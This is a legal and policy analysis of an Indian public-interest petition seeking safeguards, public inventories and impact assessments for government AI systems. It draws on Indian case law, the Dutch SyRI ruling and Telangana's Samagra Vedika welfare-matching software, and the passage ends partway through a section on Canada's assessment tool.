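The Aadhaar judgment of September 2018 is often cited on exclusion from benefits, but it gives Goswami only limited help. Petitioners argued that fingerprint checks fail for some people, especially manual labourers and the old, and that even a failure rate well below one per cent would affect millions. The judges upheld the Aadhaar requirement for welfare benefits by four to one. They found that a statute authorised it, that delivering benefits to the right people was a legitimate aim, and that the intrusion on privacy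 was proportionate. They also recorded the government's assurance that nobody entitled to a benefit would lose it because authentication had failed, and said that the rules should allow other proof of identity.

The majority treated wrongful exclusion as a defect that officials must correct, not as a reason to stop the system. This supports a right to a fallback and a remedy, but not the view that serious mistakes make a system unconstitutional. Justice Chandrachud came much nearer to Goswami's position in his dissent, which is not binding. He wrote that people's dignity and rights "cannot be made to depend on algorithms or probabilities".

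In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, a newspaper editor and others challenged the restrictions on movement and the internet shutdown that the authorities imposed in Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019. The authorities produced only sample orders, saying they had issued too many to produce them all. The Supreme Court of India (2020) rejected this excuse. It held that Article 19 includes a right to know and that the State must not make law in secret. It also held that officials who want to withhold an order must claim a specific ground on affidavit, after which a court may allow them to redact parts. The Court told the authorities to publish all such orders, present and future, so that the people affected could challenge them.

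People cannot challenge a government AI system or an internet shutdown order that they do not know exists. When the Supreme Court of India (2024) heard a complaint that the authorities were still not publishing their reviews of internet shutdowns, its provisional view was that they had to publish the review orders but perhaps not the deliberations. By analogy, *Anuradha Bhasin* supports disclosing an AI system's existence, purpose and legal basis more strongly than disclosing its source code.

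### Objections to the argument

These judgments support premise 2 well, although the requirements vary with the right at stake. The argument's weak point is premise 3, especially its claim about statutes.

**The lack of a special statute is not itself a violation.** In *Ram Jawaya Kapur v. State of Punjab* (1955), private publishers complained that a state government had taken over school textbook production without any law authorising it. The Court held that governments may act without specific legislation as long as they do not infringe anyone's rights. In *Kharak Singh v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (1962), by contrast, the police had been visiting a man's home at night under regulations with no statute behind them. The Court struck down that power because no law authorised the intrusion on his liberty.

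Whether the State needs a law to use an AI system depends on what the system does to people. The text of Articles 19 and 21 requires a law to restrict the freedoms in Article 19 or deprive someone of liberty under Article 21, while Article 14 contains no such requirement. The law need not be about AI. If a statute already empowers an officer to verify ration cards, the Centre can argue that it covers verification with software, just as it would cover verification with a spreadsheet.

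Goswami could reply that a statutory power without safeguards is sometimes not enough. In the 1996 telephone-tapping case, the Court added a procedure even though a statute already authorised tapping. This is a good argument for safeguards, but they may not have to come from a comprehensive AI law. The history of Aadhaar also counts against him. The government enrolled people for years before Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in 2016, and the majority in 2018 held that the Act validated those enrolments.

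Premise 3 is also ambiguous, because it could condemn systems that lack all three safeguards or systems that lack any one of them. On the second reading, it would condemn a system that had careful human review and full explanations but no statute of its own, and none of the judgments goes that far. As Shrivastava reports it, the main prayer is for "mandatory" human oversight and a "guaranteed" right to explanation. But an official may review each case and explain the result even where no rule requires it. The lack of a guarantee makes abuse easier, but it doesn't prove that each decision was unfair.

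**Officials already have these duties.** An officer who must give reasons for stopping a benefit must still do so when using software. The Centre could therefore argue that existing law already protects people and that courts can deal with breaches case by case. The aftermath of *Rajesh Agarwal* gives this argument some support. That single ruling enforced an existing duty without a new statute, and by March 2025 it had led banks to withdraw 783 fraud labels, on accounts worth about ₹1.13 trillion, because they had not followed natural justice.

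But the borrowers in that case were companies that had loans of hundreds of crores and some of India's best-known advocates, and they still waited nearly seven years from the directions to the judgment. Someone who loses a food ration has neither the money nor the time for that. That person may not even know that software was involved, and an official who sees only a flag may be unable to give the true reason. Data protection law doesn't reliably help either, because the DPDP Act lets the Centre exempt State agencies of its choice on grounds such as security. The objection shows that officials already have legal duties, but it doesn't show that people can enforce them.

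Many government AI systems only advise, for example by listing suspicious claims, whereas natural justice applies to decisions. The Court held in *Rajesh Agarwal* that nobody has a right to be heard before the police register a criminal complaint. It would be odd to give a suspect more rights when a tip comes from a computer than when it comes from a neighbour. In policing, then, the demand for a prior hearing is mostly mistaken, although the demands for a legal basis and for later review are not.

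The banking rules offer a sensible model for welfare. Early warning signals may lead a bank to "red-flag" an account and start an investigation, but the borrower gets notice and a chance to reply before the bank makes a finding of fraud. A welfare office could treat a software flag in the same way. But a flag can do harm by itself, because other banks can see it on a shared database. When advice becomes a decision in practice depends on how officials work, not on their job titles.

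Indian law accepts that national security may require secrecy, but the government has to justify its claim. In *Amit Iron*, the Supreme Court of India repeated an older passage that allows the State to withhold evidence where disclosure would reveal official secrets or hinder the detection of crime. In *Madhyamam Broadcasting Limited v. Union of India*, the home ministry had refused security clearance to a television channel and given its reasons to the High Court in a sealed cover, which the channel could not see. The Supreme Court of India (2023) held this unfair and applied a proportionality standard, so officials must consider whether a less restrictive course, such as a redacted summary, would protect the secret equally well.

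Applied to AI, this probably protects a police watchlist or the location of hidden cameras. Security is much less likely to justify concealing the fact that a police force uses facial recognition in public, or the law under which it does so. The security objection hardly applies to scholarship and pension software, where the main worry is that applicants will game the system.

### SyRI, a Dutch comparison

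A Dutch court faced exactly that worry. SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or "system risk indication") was a tool with which the Dutch government searched for fraud in social security, benefits and taxes. Civil liberties groups sued the State in 2018, and the main trade union federation joined them. In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges explained how it worked:

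1. Two or more public bodies, for instance a municipality and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister to run SyRI for a particular project.
2. They supplied personal data, which could come from 17 categories, including work, taxes, housing, debts, education and benefits.
3. A processing agency linked the files, replaced names and addresses with codes, and compared the records with a risk model. The model gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for less probable ones. A total above a fixed cut-off produced a potential hit.
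4. The agency restored the identities behind the hits, and analysts at the labour inspectorate checked them for errors.
5. The minister sent the public bodies a "risk report" on each person who still seemed worth investigating.

A discrepancy might produce a hit, for example if a person received social assistance as a single householder but a healthcare allowance for married couples. The minister could keep a risk report on a register for two years. Nobody had to tell the person concerned about the report. They could find out by asking, or might learn of it if an investigation followed.

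The claimants relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. An interference must be in accordance with the law, pursue a legitimate aim and be "necessary in a democratic society", which includes proportionality. These requirements are close to the *Puttaswamy* test. The court agreed with the government that fighting fraud was a pressing need and that the State should use new technology to do it. It also rejected the argument that SyRI was unnecessary because its results were poor.

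A statute had authorised SyRI since 2014. The judges did not decide whether the statute was clear and accessible enough to be a proper legal basis, because they found it disproportionate anyway. Their main reason was that the government kept the risk model, its indicators and the data used in each project secret. The government argued that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection if it disclosed them.

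Secrecy was decisive in the case because it prevented anyone from checking the government's justification. The State told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree and did not learn by itself, but the judges could not verify this. A person with a risk report could hardly contest an undisclosed calculation. It was also impossible to tell whether the model treated poverty or a migrant background as a sign of fraud. This was a serious concern because the government had used SyRI only in what it regarded as problem districts. The analysts' check did not solve these problems because their method for making the final selection was also secret.

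The court also objected that no independent body checked in advance whether a project as a whole needed so much data. It ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants.

The judgment strongly supports Goswami in one respect, because the claimants won without proving that SyRI had wrongly accused any particular person, which would have been very hard to prove about a secret system. But it also counts against his main declaration. SyRI had a statute and human checks, two of the three things whose absence Goswami called unconstitutional, and it was still unlawful. Under the Dutch court's reasoning, a law that merely authorised India's systems would not have been enough to make them lawful.

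The court said that further legal safeguards might have made up for the lack of insight into the model, so it did not treat secrecy as unlawful in every case. It also refused to order the State to disclose the models from two projects, partly because the claimants could seek them through a separate administrative procedure. Prayer D asked for considerably less. It sought a list of systems with their legal basis and safeguards, which would not reveal how any model calculates its scores.

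Indian judges may find the Dutch case persuasive, but it doesn't bind them, and the court drew on European data protection principles that India has not fully adopted. The Dutch court also had much better material than the bench in August, with one system to examine, a detailed statute and a full defence from the government, and it gave judgment almost two years after the claimants sued.

### The case for minimum safeguards

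Goswami's alternative prayer avoids most of these difficulties. Its only request was that State AI systems with civil consequences meet six minimum standards, from legality to effective remedy. The argument for it needs only premises 1 and 2 and the conclusion that officials must respect the same rights whether or not they use software. It doesn't need the claim that the lack of an AI statute is itself a violation.

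It also fits how Indian courts usually repair defective procedures. In *Rajesh Agarwal*, the Supreme Court relied on a long line of cases in which judges had read a fair-hearing requirement into rules that did not mention one, instead of striking the rules down. One was *Olga Tellis v. Bombay Municipal Corporation* (1985), about pavement dwellers in Bombay. The statute said that the city's commissioner "may, without notice" remove structures from the street. The Court read this as a discretion to be used fairly, which normally meant giving notice. A court could likewise leave a fraud-detection program running and require notice before anyone acts on its results.

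Judges can use this technique only where there is a rule to read the safeguards into, and some systems may run under nothing more than a vendor contract. A court would then have to apply Article 14 directly to the officials' actions or write a short procedure of its own, as the Supreme Court did for telephone taps.

Most of the six standards have solid legal authority behind them. *Puttaswamy* covers legality and proportionality, *Anuradha Bhasin* covers part of transparency, and the bank cases cover non-arbitrariness and some of what an effective remedy requires. Human oversight has the least authority behind it. Chaudhary argues that India needs a right to human decision-making, but this is more a case for a new right than a description of present law. The duty to give reasons is probably the best existing foundation for human oversight. In *Rajesh Agarwal* the Court said that reasons may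 be brief but must show "a due application of mind", and an officer who only copies out a score has not applied his or her mind.

Another reason to ask about safeguards, rather than whether a framework exists, is that a framework can exist and still be inadequate. In *Commitments Without Architecture*, Shekhar and Shyam (2026) approve of the bans on the most dangerous uses in the Supreme Court's own draft regulations on AI in courts. But they argue that the draft still falls short of Articles 14 and 21 because it leaves "high-risk" undefined, gives auditors no way to inspect the systems they oversee, and offers a remedy only against prohibited uses. If they are right, the judiciary could adopt all 57 regulations and still fail the test in Goswami's alternative prayer.

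The alternative declaration would have had some practical use. High Courts can also hear claims that the State has violated fundamental rights, and a pensioner in Hyderabad or Ranchi could have cited standards there that the Supreme Court had expressly applied to software, instead of arguing by analogy from cases about passports, shutdowns and bank loans. The obvious objection is that the declaration would have settled very little, because the Centre could have accepted all six standards and denied that any of its systems breached them. Judges are also reluctant to issue general statements of law that decide no dispute.

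## Which government systems are high-risk, and what a public inventory would list

Some of Goswami's requests, including the interim limits on new systems and the disclosure in prayer D, covered only high-risk AI. A ministry could have avoided these by deciding that its software was not high-risk. Indian law offers little guidance on that decision. The lack of a standard risk classification already makes reports of AI failures inefficient and unclear, according to *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* by CeRAI, a research centre at the engineering institute IIT Madras.

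### How to define "high-risk"

Goswami's interim prayer, as Shrivastava reports it, defines high-risk systems as those the State uses in fields such as welfare and policing, with civil consequences for the people affected. A chatbot that tells people when the ration office opens is a welfare system, but it has no such consequences. A program that picks income tax returns for scrutiny can have serious consequences, but tax is not among the four fields in prayer D, so the Centre could have left that program out of its affidavit.

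Within the four fields, the definition is broad. The Supreme Court reads "civil consequences" very widely, and Goswami set no minimum for how serious the effect must be. A system that delayed a scholarship by a week would arguably count as high-risk.

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 defines high-risk systems mainly through a list of uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services, policing and border control. One listed use is deciding whether someone qualifies for public benefits. A supplier can take a listed system out of the high-risk category by showing that it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people. The Act also bans some uses. For example, police may not run live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person.

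In April 2025, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to treat AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. It also listed uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. The "principal basis" test sensibly leaves out software that officials barely look at. But it also gives agencies the easy excuse that the real basis for each decision is the judgment of the clerk who signs it.

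India got a classification of its own on 4 November 2026, when CERT-In, the Centre's computer emergency response team, issued guidelines for auditing the security of AI systems. Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026) reports that every AI system, in any sector, must go into one of four tiers: low, moderate, high or critical. The tier depends on these factors:

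- how severe an AI security incident would be;
- how far the model or agent makes decisions by itself;
- how sensitive, extensive and exposed the data are;
- whether the organisation could reverse the damage or recover the data.

Each tier has its own requirements for documentation, human oversight, and the depth, frequency and independence of audits. Audits at every tier should cover nine domains, including data quality and privacy, bias and fairness, and explainability. Organisations must keep logs for 180 days and report AI security incidents to CERT-In within six hours.

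The reporting duty covers government bodies as well as companies. This is unusual in India, where almost all AI rules apply to platforms and private firms. Pattanaik (2026) had complained about this imbalance five weeks earlier in *From Guidelines to Law*.

It is unclear how far the guidelines are binding. CERT-In does not give their legal basis, a starting date or a penalty, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026), although it does rule out relaxed standards for small firms with high-risk or critical systems. CERT-In's *Advisories* page lists the guidelines separately from the agency's binding directions under section 70B of the Information Technology Act. The 2022 directions already include the six-hour deadline and the 180-day logs, so a government department that ignored the new guidelines would still have those duties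 for many incidents.

The tiers also only partly match Goswami's concerns. CERT-In's first factor is the severity of a security incident, such as a hack or a leak. A welfare program that wrongly marks a widow as a car owner has had no security incident and may be working as designed. The data factors would probably still put a large welfare database in one of the upper tiers, and the bias audit might reveal the problem. But nobody would be required to report the widow's case, within six hours or later.

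A list of uses seems the best starting point for an inventory, because officials can check it without judging how much harm their own department does. The American test and the CERT-In tiers both require that judgment. The four fields in prayer D are a crude list of uses. They needed named uses under each heading, and tax, immigration and education are obvious omissions.

### How Samagra Vedika matched people to records

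The best-known Indian system of this type is Samagra Vedika, Telangana's welfare software, developed by the private company Posidex Technologies. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), a joint investigation with Al Jazeera. The system began in 2016 as a tool for the Hyderabad police to profile people of interest. That same year the state tested it on food rations, and by 2018 it was using it for most welfare schemes. The system draws on up to 30 government databases and covers more than 30 million residents.

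A ration card entitles a poor family to heavily subsidised grain. In Telangana, a family qualifies if it earns less than ₹150,000 a year in the countryside or ₹200,000 in a city. It must not own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business such as a shop or rice mill, and no member may have a regular job. To apply these rules with software, the state must match vehicle, property and employment records to the right family. The databases have no common identifier, and clerks spell the same name in different ways.

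Amnesty International (2024), the human rights organisation, explains the technique for solving this problem, which engineers call entity resolution. The state has not released the design of its own version, but the general method works like this:

1. The software cleans the records and discards pairs that cannot match. This step is essential, because the 380 million records available to the state could form about 72 quadrillion pairs.
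2. It groups records that look roughly alike, so that it has to compare only the records within a group.
3. It compares each remaining pair on several details. Telangana appears to have used name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name.
4. A machine-learning model turns the similarities into a score for how likely the two records are to describe the same person. A pair that scores above a threshold counts as a match.
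5. The software gathers the matching records into a single profile.

Samagra Vedika then checks the profile against the eligibility rules. If the profile includes a car, the system marks the family as ineligible.

A simple rule requiring identical spelling would fail to link "N Radha Murali Krishna" with "N Radha Muralee Krishna", an example from Amnesty International. A model that allows small differences can link them, but it can also merge two different people. Samagra Vedika wrongly matched Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller in Hyderabad, with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car.

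If officials set the threshold low, the software catches more families who conceal a car but also wrongly links cars to more families who have none. Raising it reduces these false matches but lets more concealed cars go undetected. No setting eliminates both errors, so choosing one is a policy decision about how to weigh wasted grain against hungry families, even if an engineer makes it.

Amnesty International argues that governments have an incentive to set the threshold low because they need to show savings that justify the cost of the software. It points out that Telangana's presentation of the system to the World Bank began with savings and mentioned false accusations of fraud much later. The order of the presentation is only weak evidence about the threshold, which the state has not disclosed.

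### The cancelled ration cards

Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice, according to the Pulitzer Center. The Supreme Court's written order refers to 1.9 million cards, while Deccan Herald's report of the same hearing gave 2.1 million. About 163,000 of the cards were in Hyderabad, according to The Siasat Daily.

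Samagra Vedika cannot have caused all the cancellations, because the count starts two years before the state began using it. Many of the families were probably also ineligible. The state had acted on a directive from the Centre in 2016, and The News Minute reports that the state considered 17 parameters. Nobody has published how many families lost their cards because of a wrong match.

Bismillah Bee, Syed Ali's widow, is 67, peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms with 12 relatives. The state cancelled her card in 2016, left her renewal application undecided for four years, and rejected it in 2021 because her husband supposedly owned a car. The software had wrongly matched him to the car, which explains the rejection but not necessarily the 2016 cancellation. With a charity's help, she traced the car's registration number to its real owner. Officials then accepted that the software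 had made a mistake but said her family earned too much, which the journalists found was untrue.

Maher Bee applied for a card in 2018, and officials also turned her down in 2021 because of a car her family did not own. Polio had paralysed her husband's leg, and he could not drive. She told the journalists that she was paying dealers ten rupees a kilogram, instead of three, for the same subsidised rice, which they had siphoned off.

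On paper, officials could overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence. Accepting its output required neither, so officials in a hurry had an incentive to accept it.

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior civil servant in Telangana's IT department, defended Samagra Vedika to the journalists. He said that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and had led to corruption, and that departments had tested the system on samples and found it very accurate. His concern about corruption deserves weight, since corrupt officials and false claims had long cost Indian welfare schemes a great deal of money. His claim about accuracy is hard to assess because the state has not published the tests.

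### The Supreme Court's intervention

S. Q. Masood, a social activist in Hyderabad, challenged the cancellations in the Telangana High Court in 2020. The court dismissed his case in March 2021 because the government had lifted the COVID-19 lockdown. He appealed to the Supreme Court of India, where Justices L. Nageswara Rao and B. R. Gavai issued a two-page order on 27 April 2022 in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022). They told the state to have officials verify in person every card it had cancelled under the Centre's directive, and to consider cardholders' complaints without undue delay. They also directed the state's chief secretary to explain on affidavit what field checks the state had made before it cancelled the cards.

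In *'You Cannot Cancel Before Verification'*, Chowdhury (2022) reported that the judges told the state at the hearing that it could not cancel first and verify afterwards, and that the case was "not a luxury litigation".

The judges' written order in Masood's case does not mention software. Masood complained that the state had cancelled the cards without giving anyone a hearing, and the judges could deal with that without asking how the state had chosen which cards to cancel. They also ordered an affidavit about how a government programme worked. This is similar to what Goswami asked for in prayer D, although the judges in Masood's case needed the facts for a dispute they were deciding.

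The state had received 491,899 applications for verification by July 2022, the latest date for which Pulitzer Center found public figures. It had processed 205,734 of these and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. The journalists conclude that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards, and contrast this with the state's claim that it attaches a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases.

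The figures do not quite show that, because they give the success rate only among families who applied, and these families were probably more likely than others to have a good case. Some may have become eligible only after they lost their cards. On the other hand, Bismillah Bee's experience suggests that officials also turned down families who qualified, and about 1.4 million of the cancelled cards led to no application. If the state approved the remaining applications at the same rate, a total of about 37,000 families would have succeeded. It is also doubtful that the state did everything the Court had ordered, since the judges wanted it to check every cancelled card and the figures cover only people who applied. No later order in the case has been found.

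People who won in court did not always get food. In November 2023 the Telangana High Court ruled that two women petitioners were eligible, but they still had to wait for the state to issue new cards, according to The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists. When the state invited applications, it used the same technology to vet them, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

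Other states have built similar systems. Amnesty International lists Haryana's Parivar Pehchan Patra, Karnataka's Kutumba, Tamil Nadu's Makkal ID and the Family ID of Jammu and Kashmir. In Haryana, officials stopped the pensions of living people who were recorded as dead. One pensioner, aged 102, rode through Rohtak in a mock wedding procession in 2022 to prove he was alive.

### Police cameras, crime maps, rations and takedowns

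Police facial recognition counts as high-risk under almost any definition. The Delhi Police acquired their system in 2018 to trace missing children, after the Delhi High Court pressed them to do more. Two years later, the home minister told Parliament that the police had used facial recognition to identify more than 1,100 people involved in the Delhi riots, and by 2026 the police were using it on protesters at Jantar Mantar. An inventory that listed the system's purpose as finding missing children would have been out of date within two years, so an inventory needs regular updates.

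Prayer D would have covered the Delhi Police, because they report to the Centre's home ministry, but not the Telangana police, who answer to the state government. Masood is challenging the Telangana police's use of facial recognition as well, after officers in Hyderabad made him take off his mask in 2021 and photographed him. Police use of biometrics rests partly on the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, 2022. Two university students have asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the Act, according to OECD's *Delhi High Court Reviews Legal Challenge to AI-Enabled Biometric Data Collection*.

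Predictive policing is harder to classify. The Delhi Police developed their Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System with India's space agency. It maps emergency calls and crime records and marks the areas where crime is concentrated, so that commanders can send patrols there. In a 2020 paper on the system, Vidushi Marda and Shivangi Narayan warned that such data could over-represent poor neighbourhoods.

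Goswami's petition names predictive policing, but a map of predicted crime involves no decision about any particular person. The police could argue that the map has no civil consequences, but a resident whom officers stop more often because of it would disagree. The European list covers some software that assesses individuals' risk of offending, but not software that only forecasts where crime will happen.

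Face authentication compares a person's face with one stored photograph to confirm an identity, whereas facial recognition searches for a face among many. The Ministry of Women and Child Development runs an app called Poshan Tracker for the village centres that give food to pregnant women, new mothers and small children. Since July 2025, staff at the centres have had to match a recipient's face in the app before handing over take-home rations. They have complained that old phones and weak internet connections make matches fail.

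The European list of biometric uses expressly excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. This exclusion makes sense for unlocking an office door, but a failed match at a village centre can leave a child without food. Goswami's definition handles this case better because it includes the effect on the person.

Identity checks have raised similar concerns about ordinary ration cards. In December 2024 a member of Parliament asked whether compulsory electronic checks were excluding genuine cardholders, especially migrants, and how many cards each state had cancelled. The question appears in the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution's *Cancellation of Ration Cards Due to e-KYC* (2024).

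The Centre's main system for content takedown is Sahyog, a website through which officials send removal notices to social media companies. The home ministry's cybercrime centre runs it. The Karnataka High Court rejected a challenge to it by the platform X in September 2025. Sahyog automates the delivery of notices, but there is no public evidence that AI chooses what to remove. Much of the AI used in content takedown belongs to the companies. Since February 2026 they have had three hours to comply with many government orders, which encourages them to rely on automated filters.

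An inventory of the State's AI might list nothing under content regulation, because Sahyog may not count as AI and the filters don't belong to the State. Together, though, they affect what hundreds of millions of people can post.

### Whether record matching and fixed rules count as AI

The matching in Samagra Vedika is AI by the usual definitions, since a model learns from data how similar two records must be to count as a match. The next step, which makes a family ineligible if it has a car, is a fixed rule that people wrote. The European Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people. American federal policy has a similar exclusion.

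Leaving out systems that follow fixed rules would exclude some of the worst cases, such as the cancelled ration card of Santoshi Kumari's family in Jharkhand, which Chaudhary cites. Another is Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which relied on simple arithmetic. It spread people's annual income evenly across the year, compared the result with what they had reported every two weeks, and sent hundreds of thousands of them demands for money that many did not owe.

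A narrow definition would also encourage governments to relabel their software. A state that did not want to disclose a system could call it "database integration". People who lose their rations usually cannot tell which kind of program was involved, and either way they need to learn of the mistake and have it corrected.

There are good reasons to treat fixed-rule systems and learned models differently in some respects. Anyone can read a fixed rule and see whether it is lawful, while a learned model may need testing to find out what it does. A definition that covered all automation would also include payroll software and spreadsheets, and the important entries would soon be hard to find among thousands of trivial ones.

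But these are mainly reasons to require different tests of different systems. They don't justify leaving programs that follow fixed rules out of a public list. It would be better to list any program whose output officials use to refuse, stop or reduce a benefit, to single someone out for police attention, or to restrict speech. Each entry could then state the type of technology.

Goswami's interim prayer covered "automated decision-making systems" as well as AI and machine learning, but Prayer D, as reported, mentions only high-risk AI systems. A ministry could therefore have sworn a truthful affidavit that left out every program based on fixed rules.

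### What prayer D would have disclosed

Goswami wanted seven details of each system, according to The Free Press Journal. An entry for Samagra Vedika, filled in from what Pulitzer Center and Amnesty International found, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | State food security rules define who qualifies. The state would have to say what authorises the matching of records. |
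| Vendor | Posidex Technologies Private Limited |
| Purpose | Checking eligibility for welfare and detecting fraud; originally police profiling |
| Use of data | Up to 30 databases, including vehicles, property, electricity and pensions |
| Safeguards | Officials may overrule the system if they give reasons and evidence |
| Grievance mechanism | Families must prove that they are eligible after losing the benefit |
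| Audit status | Internal sample checks, unpublished; no completed outside audit |

Journalists and researchers needed many months to collect these facts, which a department official could have written down in an afternoon. Publishing them would not help anyone cheat. The legal basis is perhaps the most useful field, because an official who cannot fill it in will discover a problem before a court does.

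The fields leave out the match threshold, the error rate and the number of people the system has affected. Without that number, a reader could not tell a pilot in one district from a program that vets people across an entire state.

Prayer D would not have produced this entry, because Samagra Vedika belongs to a state government. Goswami's separate request for a complete inventory could have covered it.

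Britain and the United States already publish inventories. Since February 2024 the British government has required central departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that interacts directly with the public. Each record opens with a short summary in plain language, then gives the tool's owner and supplier, the reasons for using it, its role in decisions, its data, and its risks. The term "algorithmic tool" is broader than "AI", which avoids some of the difficulty of deciding whether systems that follow fixed rules count as AI.

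UK departments were slow to comply. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that no Whitehall department had registered a system since the requirement took effect, and the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. The requirement is government policy, not statute, so a department could publish nothing without breaking the law. Departments may also withhold details that would be exempt under freedom of information law.

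American agencies have had a stronger duty since December 2020, when a presidential order told them to list their uses of AI every year. Congress put the requirement into law in 2022. By December 2024 agencies had disclosed more than 1,700 uses and classed 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate information in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined. Some listed systems that were not AI. The inventories also leave out the intelligence agencies and most military uses.

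An affidavit might have avoided some of these failures, because an official who swears to a false list risks punishment for perjury or contempt of court. But it would have been a single disclosure, and ministries keep buying new software. A standing register with an annual sworn statement would combine the advantages of both.

The European Union's way of registering police AI systems may also suit India. Its AI Act requires public authorities to register their high-risk systems in a database, but only regulators can see the entries on law enforcement and migration. A similar rule would answer much of the Centre's likely objection about national security, although the public would still have to trust the regulator.

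### What is already public in India

Parliament has begun to collect some of this information. In March 2026 the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, whose members come from both houses, published *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*. The committee had questioned officials from the home, defence, finance and civil aviation ministries, among others, as well as from the tax authorities and the Central Bureau of Investigation. Because the report goes ministry by ministry, it is the nearest thing India has to an official survey of AI in the Union government.

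The committee's opening list of examples includes DigiYatra, which uses AI to speed passengers through airports, and NAYAN AI, which has worked with the Delhi Police to monitor traffic and roads. The descriptions give each system's purpose and usually the body behind it, but they mostly cover benefits and don't include a legal basis, a way to complain or audit results.

Shiksha Setu, an attendance app used by Assam's state government, shows why those fields matter. The committee classes the app as AI-based and reports that it "identified and removed 4 lakh ghost students", meaning pupils who existed only on paper, and that the state saved money on school meals, uniforms and textbooks. Many of the 400,000 may well have been fictitious, but the committee does not say in its description how anyone checked. Telangana, too, at first described the ration cards it cancelled as fraudulent. If only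 2% of the removals in Assam were mistakes, 8,000 real children would have lost their entitlement.

The report also suggests that people who aren't experts can deal with questions like Goswami's, since Members of Parliament put similar ones to ministries and received written answers.

The Right to Information Act is the other main source. Any citizen can send a public authority a request for information for a fee of ten rupees, and the authority normally has 30 days to answer. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, has used such requests to build a public tracker of well over a hundred facial recognition projects. Requests by journalists and researchers also revealed how the data that Samagra Vedika processes is structured, and Amnesty International used this information in planning an outside test of the software.

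Refusals are common when a private company owns the software. Telangana's IT department refused to release Samagra Vedika's source code because the company had "rights over" it. The relevant exemption, section 8(1)(d), protects trade secrets and commercial confidences whose disclosure would harm a company's competitive position, unless a larger public interest justifies disclosure. Amnesty International points out that the department did not consider the public interest. It had a duty to do so, and the case for disclosure is strong because the program helps decide whether families can afford to eat. Governments could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring disclosure in their software contracts.

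For policing and surveillance, the main obstacles to disclosure under the Right to Information Act are the exemptions for national security and for information that would impede an investigation. Section 24 goes further by exempting listed security and intelligence organisations from the Act, except for information about alleged corruption or human rights violations. The list includes the Central Bureau of Investigation, the Enforcement Directorate, which investigates money laundering, and NATGRID, which links databases for security agencies. In November 2023 the central government added CERT-In, which wrote the AI audit guidelines, so citizens cannot normally use the Act to ask it how government bodies have performed under them.

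The DPDP Act also widened the exemption for personal information by removing its built-in public interest test, effective November 2025. This may make it harder to obtain the name of the official responsible for a system, though a general clause still allows disclosure when the public interest outweighs the harm.

These exemptions give an ordinary welfare ministry little reason to withhold a system's purpose, vendor or legal basis. Section 4 of the Act already requires public authorities to publish how they make decisions and run subsidy programmes, even if nobody requests it. A ministry that uses software to decide who receives a subsidy could reasonably treat an inventory entry as part of that duty.

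## Algorithmic impact assessments

Besides a public inventory of the systems the State uses, Goswami wanted algorithmic impact assessments, which would examine whom each system might harm and what officials must do about it. The idea comes from environmental law, where a 1969 US statute required federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* defines an assessment as covering a system's effects on society before its introduction and throughout its use.

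An algorithmic impact assessment covers a system in a particular use. The face check at village food centres would need a very different assessment if it were used only to unlock an office door.

### How it differs from other checks

A data protection impact assessment is narrower. It examines whether an organisation needs the personal data it processes, what risks the processing creates for people and how to reduce them. In India, the DPDP Act lets the Centre designate an organisation as a "significant data fiduciary", for example because it holds a great deal of sensitive data. Under the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025, such an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment and an audit every twelve months and have the main findings reported to the Data Protection Board. It must also check that its technical measures, including its algorithmic software, are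 unlikely to put people's rights at risk. Under the timetable the Centre set in November 2025, these duties begin in May 2027.

The check on software comes fairly close to what Goswami wanted. But the duties apply only to organisations the Centre designates, and the Centre can exempt State agencies from the Act. Organisations must repeat the assessment every year but need not do it before deployment, and the Rules don't require anyone to publish it.

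Bias audits and security audits are tests of how a system performs. Suppose that a state uses software to stop pensions when it finds a record of the pensioner's death:

- A security audit tests whether an outsider could steal or alter the records.
- A bias audit measures whether the software wrongly stops more pensions in some groups than in others.
- A data protection impact assessment asks whether the pension office needs all these records and how it protects them.
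- An algorithmic impact assessment also asks what living pensioners lose while a mistake lasts, how they can prove that they are alive, and whether the office should visit them before it stops paying.

An algorithmic impact assessment can draw on other checks but can't replace them. In Canada, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment and, separately, to test for bias and assess security risks.

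### Canada's tool, step by step

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound most federal departments since April 2020. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, sets administrative rules for those departments. Its Secretariat maintains the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which is an online questionnaire.

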